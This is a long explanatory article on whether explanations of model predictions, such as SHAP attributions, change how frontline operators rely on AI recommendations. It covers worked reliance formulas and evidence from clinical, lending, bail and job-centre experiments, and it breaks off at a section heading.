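# Does explaining a model's reasoning to frontline operators change real-world outcomes?

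## What operators are shown and how its effect is tested

Frontline staff in many lines of work now receive predictions from models to inform their decisions. A nurse might see a score for a patient's risk of sepsis, a loan officer a credit rating, and a job counsellor an estimate of how likely a client is to stay unemployed. The score often comes with an explanation of why the model gave that result for that person. The field that develops these explanations is usually called explainable AI.

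At LinkedIn, a sales representative deciding which customers to call may see only a propensity score of 0.85, in the top 2% of accounts. The score estimates how likely the customer is to buy more job slots when its contract comes up for renewal, and it comes from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with over 100 inputs. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a tool that adds sentences below the score, starting with the fact that the customer's paid job posts rose from 10 to 15 in the last month. These sentences don't change the recommendation, but they may affect whether the representative believes it, whether they call the customer, and whether the customer buys.

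The operator here is the representative, who receives a model's recommendation at work and decides what to do with it. Yang and colleagues start from the worry that staff will not use a model they cannot follow, so one hope is that the extra sentence of explanation will make staff accept more recommendations. Another is that it will help staff catch errors. For example, a doctor who notices that a model has relied on an irrelevant test result can reject the advice. These hopes can conflict, because an explanation that makes staff accept more of everything also makes them accept more bad advice.

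Operators may also be shown explanations for legal reasons. The EU AI Act's current rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help, so it does not oblige anyone to display a particular explanation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

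### What an operator can be given

The simplest option is an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up a few weighted inputs, whose rule the operator can read directly. Because the rule is the model, the explanation necessarily matches the computation. Explanations of more complex models are added afterwards, so their faithfulness to the computation is always in question.

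A feature attribution lists the inputs ("features") that moved a prediction most. For images, the usual equivalent is a heatmap, which marks the regions of a scan that counted most towards a diagnosis. A written rationale gives reasons in sentences. LinkedIn's software builds these sentences from templates and chooses which to show by how heavily the model weighted the inputs behind them. The line about job posts is therefore a true statement about the customer, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Finally, before operators see any cases, an employer can train them in what data the model uses, what data is missing and where the model tends to go wrong.

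Most of the research, at least in medicine, uses explanation methods added on to a model. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical systems with explanations. Over 80% used added-on methods, typically SHAP for tabular data and Grad-CAM heatmaps for images.

### SHAP, step by step

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. One employee's share is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the employees and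 its prediction as the profit.

An invented sales model has three inputs: paid job posts, views per job and recent hires. With no information about a customer, the expected prediction is the model's average, 0.35, which SHAP calls the base value. For one customer the model predicts 0.85, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.50 among the inputs. It does this by revealing them one at a time and measuring how much each changes the expected prediction. In this example, posts alone raise it by 0.20 and views alone by 0.10, but the two together raise it by 0.40, because the model gives extra views more weight when the customer is also posting more. Hires add 0.10 regardless of which other inputs have been revealed. Posts therefore add 0.20 if they are revealed before views and 0.30 if they are revealed after, so SHAP averages each input's contribution over every order.

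| Order of reveal | Posts | Views | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, views, hires | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Posts, hires, views | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Views, posts, hires | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Views, hires, posts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hires, posts, views | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hires, views, posts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **0.25** | **0.15** | **0.10** |

Base value plus contributions gives back the prediction: 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.85. In general, for n inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

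φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are available. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other division of this additive kind meets three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

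The proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of v also has consequences. Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so the software has to fill the gap with a fixed reference value, values from randomly chosen other customers, or values from customers who resemble this one in the inputs already revealed. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the reference value is zero and one input is a person's gender. If the developer codes male as 0, being male contributes nothing to the prediction for a man. If the developer instead codes male as 1 and adjusts the model so that its predictions stay the same, being male contributes −10.

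### Why it describes the model and not the world

When SHAP "removes" an input, it changes a number fed to the model and does nothing to the customer. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, shows why this matters, using a simulated subscription business in which the true causes were known. They trained a model to predict which customers would renew, and SHAP credited reported bugs with raising the chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect and running into one made renewal less likely, but heavy users who needed the product both reported more bugs and renewed more often. SHAP also showed discounts lowering the chance of renewal, because the simulated sales force gave them to customers it expected to lose. The true effect of discounts was small and positive, so a representative who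 took the explanation as advice would withhold a discount that might have kept the customer.

Operators can easily mistake a feature attribution for a causal claim. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) argue in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that attributions are worded like causal claims, in the form "because the input is such, the outcome is such". A job counsellor who reads that being over 55 raised a client's risk score might naturally conclude that age keeps people out of work, which may or may not be true. The attribution shows only that the age field raised the model's output.

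Correlated inputs cause a different problem. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) analyzed what happens when one column of the data duplicates another and the software fills gaps from similar cases. Applying their formulas to the invented sales model with a second, identical views column raises the credit for posts from 0.25 to about 0.27. Each views column gets about 0.07, so the total for views drops from 0.15 to 0.13. Hires stay at 0.10 but move from last place to second. A representative who sees only the top two reasons now reads about hires instead of views, though the prediction is the same for every real customer.

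Retraining a model can also change the reasons operators are shown. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that SHAP values can shift substantially after even a slight change in the model, especially when inputs carry overlapping information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that better engineering cannot fully remove the problem. When two inputs carry much the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. A ranking that accurately describes each model must then change from one model to another, and a ranking that never changes must either misdescribe some of the models or report a tie. For example, if a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, and the debt ratio first in the other half.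 The reason given to a refused applicant may change accordingly. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models reduced flips to below 1%, but meant reporting some inputs as tied. The theorem covers a model's overall ranking of its inputs, while operators mostly see the reasons for a single case, but those reasons are probably unstable too.

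### From explanation to outcome

An explanation can help a patient or a borrower only if the operator looks at it and it changes what they believe about the specific recommendation. That change in belief has to affect whether they accept or override the recommendation, which has to lead to a different decision, and the new decision has to improve the outcome. Researchers can measure something at each step, but a result at one step is weak evidence about the next.

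Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to measure attention in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 clinically trained participants whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Everyone got the same AI advice, and half could also open a card pointing to the part of the image worth checking. When the advice was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray more often and looked at the X-ray for longer. The card did not simply raise acceptance of the advice.

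Researchers usually measure belief by asking operators to rate their trust or confidence, for example from 1 to 5. They measure reliance by observing behaviour. The crudest measure is compliance, the overall share of recommendations that operators accept, which cannot show whether they have become more discerning or just more obedient. To distinguish the two, researchers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations. If an explanation produces calibrated trust, the gap between those rates widens. Researchers can also record a decision before the advice appears and again afterwards. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion.

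Judging whether a decision was right requires a standard, which some fields lack. Doctors, for example, disagree widely about how much fluid to give in sepsis. Outcomes such as recovery, repayment or revenue take time to appear and depend on much besides the operator. The value of a change in how often operators accept the model's advice depends on which cases it affects.

### Isolating the explanation

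Separating the effect of an explanation from the effect of the recommendation requires a recommendation-only comparison, in which the control group gets the same recommendation from the same model without the explanation. If a hospital gives one group of doctors an explained recommendation and another group nothing, and the first group does better, the recommendation alone may be the cause. LinkedIn's randomised test has this limitation, since it compared accounts with the explained alerts to accounts with no alerts.

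In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for sepsis patients described on a screen. Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI suggestion, and some with the AI suggestion plus a feature attribution. Compared with no advice, the explained suggestion shifted fluid doses by 85 ml an hour and the unexplained suggestion by 90. For the blood-pressure drug, the two shifts were equal. The explanation, at least in this simple form, added no detectable effect to that of the advice, though it would have looked powerful if the explained suggestion had been compared only with no advice.

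The effect of an explanation is harder to test with interpretable models, because an employer that replaces a complex model with an interpretable one usually changes the recommendations as well as how easy they are to understand. A clean test has to use the same interpretable model for both groups and hide its rule from one of them.

### What each kind of study can show

Surveys are cheap to run, but what operators think of an explanation is a poor guide to what they do with it. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Clinical samples also tend to be small, typically fewer than 25 clinicians in the studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed.

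Mock tasks, with invented or historical cases, let researchers plant errors and count who catches them. Han and colleagues made the advice wrong in 6 of 24 cases, which no hospital could do with real patients. But mock tasks are less realistic, because a patient on a screen does not get better or worse in response to a dose. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, also argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how the researchers would score it. For example, participants who don't know how often the model is right can hardly know how far to rely on it. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed judgement, only 10 met this standard.

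Field experiments, which randomise real operators doing their ordinary work, are the best way to measure outcomes, but much depends on what the researchers randomise. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. The judge might ignore the score throughout for the sake of consistency, or apply its patterns to the cases without it. Raji and Liu also model how people's response to a score could grow as they see it more often, and weaken as they see more alarms or visible mistakes. If they are right, a trial that covers half the cases can misjudge the effect of full adoption. Wan and colleagues avoided the problem by randomising whole job centres. Counsellors in all six centres saw the model's risk rating, and those in three also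 saw SHAP explanations. But with so few centres, a local difference between offices can look like an effect of the explanation, so confidence in the result depends partly on the researchers' argument that the offices were comparable.

Before-and-after comparisons are often the only evidence an organisation has once a system is running. They measure real outcomes at full scale. But a hospital may introduce an alert, its explanation and staff training in the same month, and its patients may be changing too. Even if outcomes improve a lot, the explanation may not have contributed.

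## How changes in reliance become changes in outcomes

When a decision has only two possible answers, such as lend or refuse, an operator who overrides a wrong recommendation always ends up with the right decision. The accuracy of operator and model together then depends on three numbers: how often the model is right (p), how often the operator accepts a right recommendation (a), and how often the operator accepts a wrong one (b). The operator can reach a right decision by accepting a right recommendation, which happens in a share p·a of cases, or by overriding a wrong one, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − b). Together these give

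joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their analysis on the same sum.

In an invented example, a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, operators accept 70% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. They make 56 correct acceptances and 10 correct overrides, so 66% of their decisions are correct. An explanation that only persuades operators to accept more recommendations raises both acceptance rates by 20 points, and their accuracy rises to 78%. An explanation that helps operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones raises acceptance of right ones to 90% and cuts acceptance of wrong ones to 30%, which brings their accuracy to 86%. The last column of the table shows the results at the same acceptance rates if the model's accuracy falls to 40%, as it might if a lender's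 applicants changed sharply after a recession.

| What operators see | Accept when right (a) | Accept when wrong (b) | Joint accuracy, p = 0.8 | Joint accuracy, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 70% | 50% | 66% | 58% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 70% | 78% | 54% |
| Explanation that helps discriminate | 90% | 30% | 86% | 78% |
| Model alone | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

Raising a and b by the same amount d changes joint accuracy by p·d − (1 − p)·d, or d(2p − 1). The persuasive explanation therefore adds 12 points when the model is right 80% of the time, has no effect at 50%, and subtracts 4 points at 40%. The explanation that helps operators discriminate adds 20 points in both columns, because raising a by d and lowering b by d adds d for any p. An employer that tested both explanations only while the model was working well would see both improve accuracy, and might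 not realise that the persuasive one would lower it if the model's accuracy fell below 50%.

The acceptance rates may change. If operators become less responsive after seeing mistakes, as Raji and Liu suppose, persuasion would do less damage. But operators have to find out about the errors first, and a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults.

### Beating the model alone

With the model at 80%, the persuaded operators do better than the unaided ones but still worse than the model would do without them. The pair beats the model alone only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones:

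(1 − p)(1 − b) > p(1 − a)

To improve on a model that is right with probability p, operators must be more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the ratio must exceed 4. In the example, it is about 1.7 without an explanation, 3 with the persuasive explanation and 7 with the one that helps operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19, so operators need to be very good at spotting errors.

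Operators who override a model too often cannot outperform it. A model with 90% accuracy makes 10 errors in 100 cases, so anyone who overrides it more than 20 times must overturn more right recommendations than wrong ones. In small tests, an operator can also beat the model by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who can't tell right advice from wrong, and who accepts 7 of 10 recommendations from a model with 70% accuracy, has an 18% chance of outscoring it.

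### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

In the formula, b is the rate of over-reliance and 1 − a is the rate of under-reliance. Many experiments instead report how often people agree with the model or how often they switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, points out that neither number shows whether people were right to agree or to switch.

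Even separate acceptance rates can exaggerate the model's influence, because an operator may accept advice that matches what they already thought. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person's first answer and the advice agree. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and researchers look at the cases where the first decision differs from the advice.

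Two measures come from those cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. If a doctor starts with 40 wrong diagnoses that the model gets right, and corrects 30 of them, the score is 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. An explanation that only persuades people will tend to raise the first score and lower the second.

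When an experiment asks people for a first decision, they may anchor on it. The first decision also acts as a safeguard that many workplaces lack, because operators there see the case and the score at the same time.

### Telling calibrated trust from compliance

In the formula's terms, an explanation that improves calibration widens the gap between a and b, while one that only produces compliance raises both.

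*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a small pilot in which 121 online participants decided on 12 loan applications with advice from a model, which was wrong on four. Some participants also saw the profit or loss that the model expected from each option. They followed the advice more often than participants who saw either no explanation or a list of important inputs, and the increase was largest where the advice was wrong. These preliminary results suggest that seeing the expected profit or loss made participants more compliant and somewhat worse at telling good advice from bad.

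Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment of their own in which the model was right 57% of the time. Their figures imply that participants without explanations accepted 67% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. When the explanation highlighted only inputs relevant to the task, those rates became 66% and 55%, and participants' accuracy fell from about 60% to 57%. When it highlighted gendered inputs, the rates fell to 63% and 48%. Overall acceptance therefore rose with the first kind of explanation and fell with the second, but neither widened the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations.

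Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this distinction to measure lost performance. They first estimate the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the model's in each case. They then calculate the best possible score for someone who accepts the model's answer as often as the participants did, but in the right cases. The difference between these two scores is reliance loss, which comes from accepting the model's answer too often or too rarely. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the model's answer in the wrong cases.

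A simplified version of the published method separates two sources of error in the invented example. The persuaded operators accept 86 of 100 recommendations. With perfect selection, they would accept all 80 right ones and 6 wrong ones, and make 94 correct decisions. They actually make 78. Accepting too often accounts for 6 of the 22 errors, and choosing the wrong cases to accept accounts for the other 16. The published method uses a less demanding benchmark, because its ideal decision-maker knows only what the available information supports.

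Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and others, in which online participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not significantly improved results, and the original team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants accepted the advice too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions (discrimination loss), and the explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants had less discrimination loss when told how accurate the AI was than when shown a heatmap of important words. Knowing where a model tends to fail may matter more to operators than knowing how it reached an answer.

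### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a missed case of sepsis is usually much worse than an unnecessary test. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as overriding a right one. In the example with the model at 80%, the unaided operators then cause 74 units of harm per 100 cases, from 10 wrong acceptances at 5 units each and 24 wrong overrides at 1 unit each. The persuaded operators cause 78, even though they make fewer mistakes. Operators who can discriminate cause 38, and the model alone causes 100. In general, an equal rise in both acceptance rates reduces harm only if p/(1 − p), the ratio of right to wrong recommendations, is greater than the ratio of the two harms. Here the first ratio is 4 and the second is 5, so harm increases.

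How much harm an error does usually depends on its direction, as in the Dane County bail trial. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that showing the judge a recommendation raised agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points and left the rate of wrong decisions unchanged. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who would not have offended or missed court if released without it. How bad that is depends on how a community weighs needless bail against crime, so the researchers' framework can weight the two errors differently.

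The trial also had missing outcomes. A court never learns what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it, so nobody can count the needless bail decisions directly. But because the researchers randomised the cases, both groups should contain the same share of defendants who would have caused no trouble without cash bail. The group with more of these defendants released must have had fewer needless bail decisions, so the researchers can compare the two error rates.

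### When better decisions change nothing

An explanation can improve an operator's judgement without changing what they do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a doctor considering a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds nothing, and something in between for not doing one. If that middle score is 0.5, the biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. If an explanation moves the doctor's estimate from 60% to 80%, the patient still has the same biopsy.

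The same paper proves that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Any benefit must come from helping real people use information they would otherwise miss, so researchers can estimate the most an explanation could achieve before testing it on anyone. For the biopsy decision, which drew on hospital records and chest X-rays, perfect use of the available information would score about 0.12 higher than making the same choice for every patient, an improvement of roughly a quarter.

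Capacity sets another limit. If a sales team can make 50 calls a week and already has 70 good prospects, an explanation that helps it recognise 90 can raise revenue only by changing which customers get the calls. And if frequent alarms weaken people's response, as Raji and Liu also suppose, staff may act on a smaller proportion of warnings when an employer lowers the warning threshold to catch more cases.

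Even a changed decision may have little effect on the outcome. In the example, the explanation that helps operators discriminate produces 20 more correct decisions per 100 cases. If one patient in ten recovers only with the right treatment, those 20 decisions produce two more recoveries. A trial large enough to detect the change in decisions could easily be too small to detect the extra recoveries.

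### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups as a multiple of the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). For decision tasks, the second difference was g = −0.27.

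People and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One team found both patterns using the same interface for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison.

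*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, partly differs on that point. It used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). However, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

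That link is weak evidence that explanations help people discriminate. It comes from comparing experiments that may differ in much besides the explanation, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They report the link only for gains over people alone, and people would also make such gains by simply following a good model, as they did with the persuasive explanation in the worked example. The researchers also excluded simple predictive models, so the result may not apply to the risk scores many nurses and loan officers see.

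Experiments that show the recommendation and the explanation separately provide more direct evidence, though for fewer tasks. In the visual reasoning part of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of support that researchers added to it.

### What mock tasks leave out

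Nearly all of this evidence comes from mock tasks, and few of the participants resemble frontline staff. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI. A nurse or loan officer may have information about a case that the model lacks, and using it is one of the main ways an operator could catch the model's errors. A crowd worker who sees the same few inputs as the model has much less information for checking its output. Single-session studies also can't show whether staff stop reading explanations after a month, or lose the skill to decide without them.

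Researchers also choose how often the model is wrong, which affects how much compliance appears to help. The lending model that Jakubik and colleagues used was right 85% of the time on their data, but on only 8 of the 12 applications in the test. By the formula, an equal rise in acceptance of correct and incorrect advice would raise joint accuracy about half as much in the experiment as it would if the model were right 85% of the time. Readers can correct for this if a study reports the two acceptance rates separately, but not if it reports only joint accuracy. No real loan depended on the participants' choices, and the "correct" answer was whichever option a statistical estimate favoured.

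## Explanations and confidence among job counsellors

Wan and colleagues ran their job-centre experiment with professional counsellors and real clients at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. All counsellors saw a model's rating of each client's risk of long-term unemployment, defined as a year or more involuntarily out of work. The 79 counsellors in three randomly chosen centres also saw a SHAP explanation of the rating, and the 77 in the other three did not.

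*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) found that, on average, explanations slightly raised counsellors' confidence in their final decisions and had a negligible effect on their quality. Two later papers from the same experiment looked for larger effects among particular kinds of client.

### A counsellor's steps

Almost everyone in the country who loses a job registers with the service, because unemployment benefits depend on it. At registration, the counsellor took the client's details and ran the model. The model combined many decision trees and used 95 inputs, 89 about the client and six about the job centre. The screen showed a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. Internal rules also required counsellors to look at the rating from the service's older model.

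In the treated centres, the screen also showed six inputs and whether each had raised or lowered the risk. A high rating came with the six that had raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. A counsellor looking at a high rating therefore saw no reasons against it, even if other facts about the client had lowered the prediction.

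The counsellor then kept or replaced the rating, and scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. They never learned whether their ratings were right.

The confidence score measures how sure people are of a decision, which can change even when the decision doesn't. *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022) also reports confidence ratings, from a survey of 138 people who rated their confidence in a model's predicted legal decision before and after seeing SHAP values. Judges became markedly more confident, while some other groups hardly changed. But the survey had no comparison group that rated the prediction twice without seeing the explanation, so the judges may have become more confident just from considering it again.

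### Inferring what counsellors believed

Wan and colleagues used counsellors' decisions to infer what the counsellors thought caused long-term unemployment, rather than asking them. They did this in two ways, both using LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful inputs.

The first regression predicted the counsellor's final rating from the client's characteristics. The researchers narrowed it to seven inputs, including age, past long-term unemployment and whether the client's last contract had simply ended. A social integration subsidy, a form of income support, counted most heavily towards a high rating.

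The second regression predicted overrides. Counsellors tended to raise the model's rating for non-EU citizens, people from Portuguese-speaking African countries, and people with a ninth-grade education. They also tended to raise it for clients with no subsidy, no personal employment plan or no history of long-term unemployment. They tended to lower it for graduates, former students and people looking for a first job.

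The first method has a serious weakness, because if counsellors keep most of the model's ratings, their final ratings will resemble the model's whatever they believe. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this regression describes counsellor and model combined, but assume that it comes close to describing the counsellor alone. Their later paper gives reason to doubt that. They ran a similar regression on the model's own predictions, and five of the seven supposed beliefs appeared there too, with the subsidy again having the most weight. People who received the subsidy tended to get high final ratings, yet counsellors tended to lower the model's rating for them. Perhaps the model gave the subsidy a lot of weight and counsellors thought it gave too much. Overrides are probably a better guide than final ratings to what counsellors believed.

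### The effect on confidence

For each client, the researchers counted how many of the six listed inputs were among the inferred beliefs. In the control centres, they used the six inputs the screen would have shown. They then compared the explanation's effect on clients with many matches to its effect on clients with few.

The explanation's effect on confidence was 0.28 points higher for clients with four or more matches than for clients with none. The gap shrank to 0.08 when the comparison group also included clients with one match, and to 0.03 when it also included clients with two. The table gives the average confidence implied by the regressions for each group, with differences calculated before rounding.

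| Decision and number of matches | No explanation | SHAP shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any decision, no match | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Any decision, four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |
| Rating raised, no match | 3.81 | 3.73 | −0.09 |
| Rating raised, two or more | 3.61 | 3.79 | +0.18 |
| Rating lowered, no match | 3.79 | 3.66 | −0.13 |
| Rating lowered, two or more | 3.78 | 3.76 | −0.02 |

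Most of the 0.28 therefore comes from counsellors losing confidence when the explanation listed none of the causes they already believed in, and very little from gaining confidence when it listed some. The estimate of counsellors' average confidence for clients with no match is much less precise than the others, so such clients were probably rare, which would fit the small average effect.

The gain in confidence is clearer for overrides. When counsellors raised a rating and the screen listed at least two of the six inputs that usually led them to do so, they were 0.18 points more confident than counsellors without an explanation. Two of the six inputs concern nationality, so explanations may have made some counsellors more confident in rating foreign clients as higher risk. The analysis pools all six, so it cannot isolate the effect of nationality.

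### Why agreement might feel like evidence

Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. A counsellor who thinks that employers avoid older applicants may take "over 56", listed as a reason for a high rating, as independent evidence for this belief, although the list describes the model and not the labour market.

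The one-sided lists may have made this worse. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) treats biased inference by users as a separate kind of explanation failure. One of its examples is that lay users may give negative information more weight than equally strong positive information. Counsellors are not lay users, but when a rating was high, they saw only negative information.

Becoming more confident would not necessarily be a mistake. Age helped a model trained on many past cases make predictions, which is some evidence that the counsellor's experience of older clients is typical. But the risk score already reflects whatever the model learned from age, and counsellors in both arms could see the score. Matching reasons also suggest that the counsellor and the model are relying on the same fact, so their agreement should count for less than if the model had based the same rating on different facts.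 Counsellors lost confidence when nothing matched, and some doubt may have been sensible, because an unfamiliar list can be a sign that the model is using something irrelevant.

The count of matches also ignores whether the counsellor and the model agree about what an input implies, which is a further problem for the confirmation explanation. Suppose the model rates a client as low risk partly because they have never been unemployed for long, and the counsellor thinks this means little and raises the rating. The researchers still count that input as a match. The counsellor may be more confident because the explanation exposed what looks like the model's mistake, which is one thing employers hope explanations will do. The gain of 0.18 could come from confirmation bias or from successful error-spotting, and confidence scores alone cannot show which.

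If it is confirmation bias, clients could suffer even when the ratings are fair. Wan and colleagues imagine two clients at equally high risk, with not enough help for both. The counsellor may favour the client whose rating they feel surer about, and the two may differ only in which inputs the screen listed.

### When the explanation contradicted counsellors

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) checked the ratings against what happened to clients, using unemployment records collected in December 2021. They counted a high rating as a prediction of long-term unemployment and a medium or low rating as a prediction that the client would avoid it.

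They looked for an input that counsellors and the model treated differently, and found college education. The model tended to associate a degree with higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' risk ratings. Both could be right if a degree helps people find work in general, but the graduates who register hold out longer for a suitable job.

The main analysis covers 5,728 clients whom the model rated high risk. Final ratings were 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the centres with explanations than in those without when college education was not among the six inputs. The gap widened by 10.4 points, to about 14, when it was. Zejnilović and colleagues' finding of a negligible effect on quality can still hold if most clients had low or medium ratings.

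A second set of regressions separates the ratings that counsellors kept from those they overrode. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of showing the explanation for each group.

| High rating | Effect on accuracy (points) | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, college not listed | −2 | −0.01 |
| Kept, college listed | −7 | +0.17 |
| Overridden, college not listed | +2 | +0.10 |
| Overridden, college listed | −19 | −0.06 |

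The damage was greatest when counsellors overrode a high rating after seeing college education listed as a reason for it. In the control centres, overrides for the corresponding clients were right about 27 points more often than other overrides of high ratings, so counsellors apparently had some ability to spot graduates the model had overrated. In the centres with explanations, that advantage was only about 5 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the one input they disputed and away from other relevant facts about the client.

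These split figures need some caution because the explanation may have changed which ratings counsellors chose to override. If it did, the overridden clients in the two arms were different kinds of people. This problem doesn't affect the overall drop of 10.4 points.

The confidence results also do not fit well with confirmation bias. Counsellors who kept the high rating became more confident when the screen listed a reason that contradicted what counsellors generally believed. Wan and colleagues think the explanation cleared up their confusion about why a graduate was rated highly. Without the explanation, counsellors who kept these ratings were about 0.10 points less confident than those who kept other high ratings. So an explanation can raise confidence by matching an operator's beliefs or by clearing up confusion, but accuracy did not improve in the second case.

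Counsellors may still have good reason not to simply defer to a model. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about clients' prospects.

### Six centres and a pandemic

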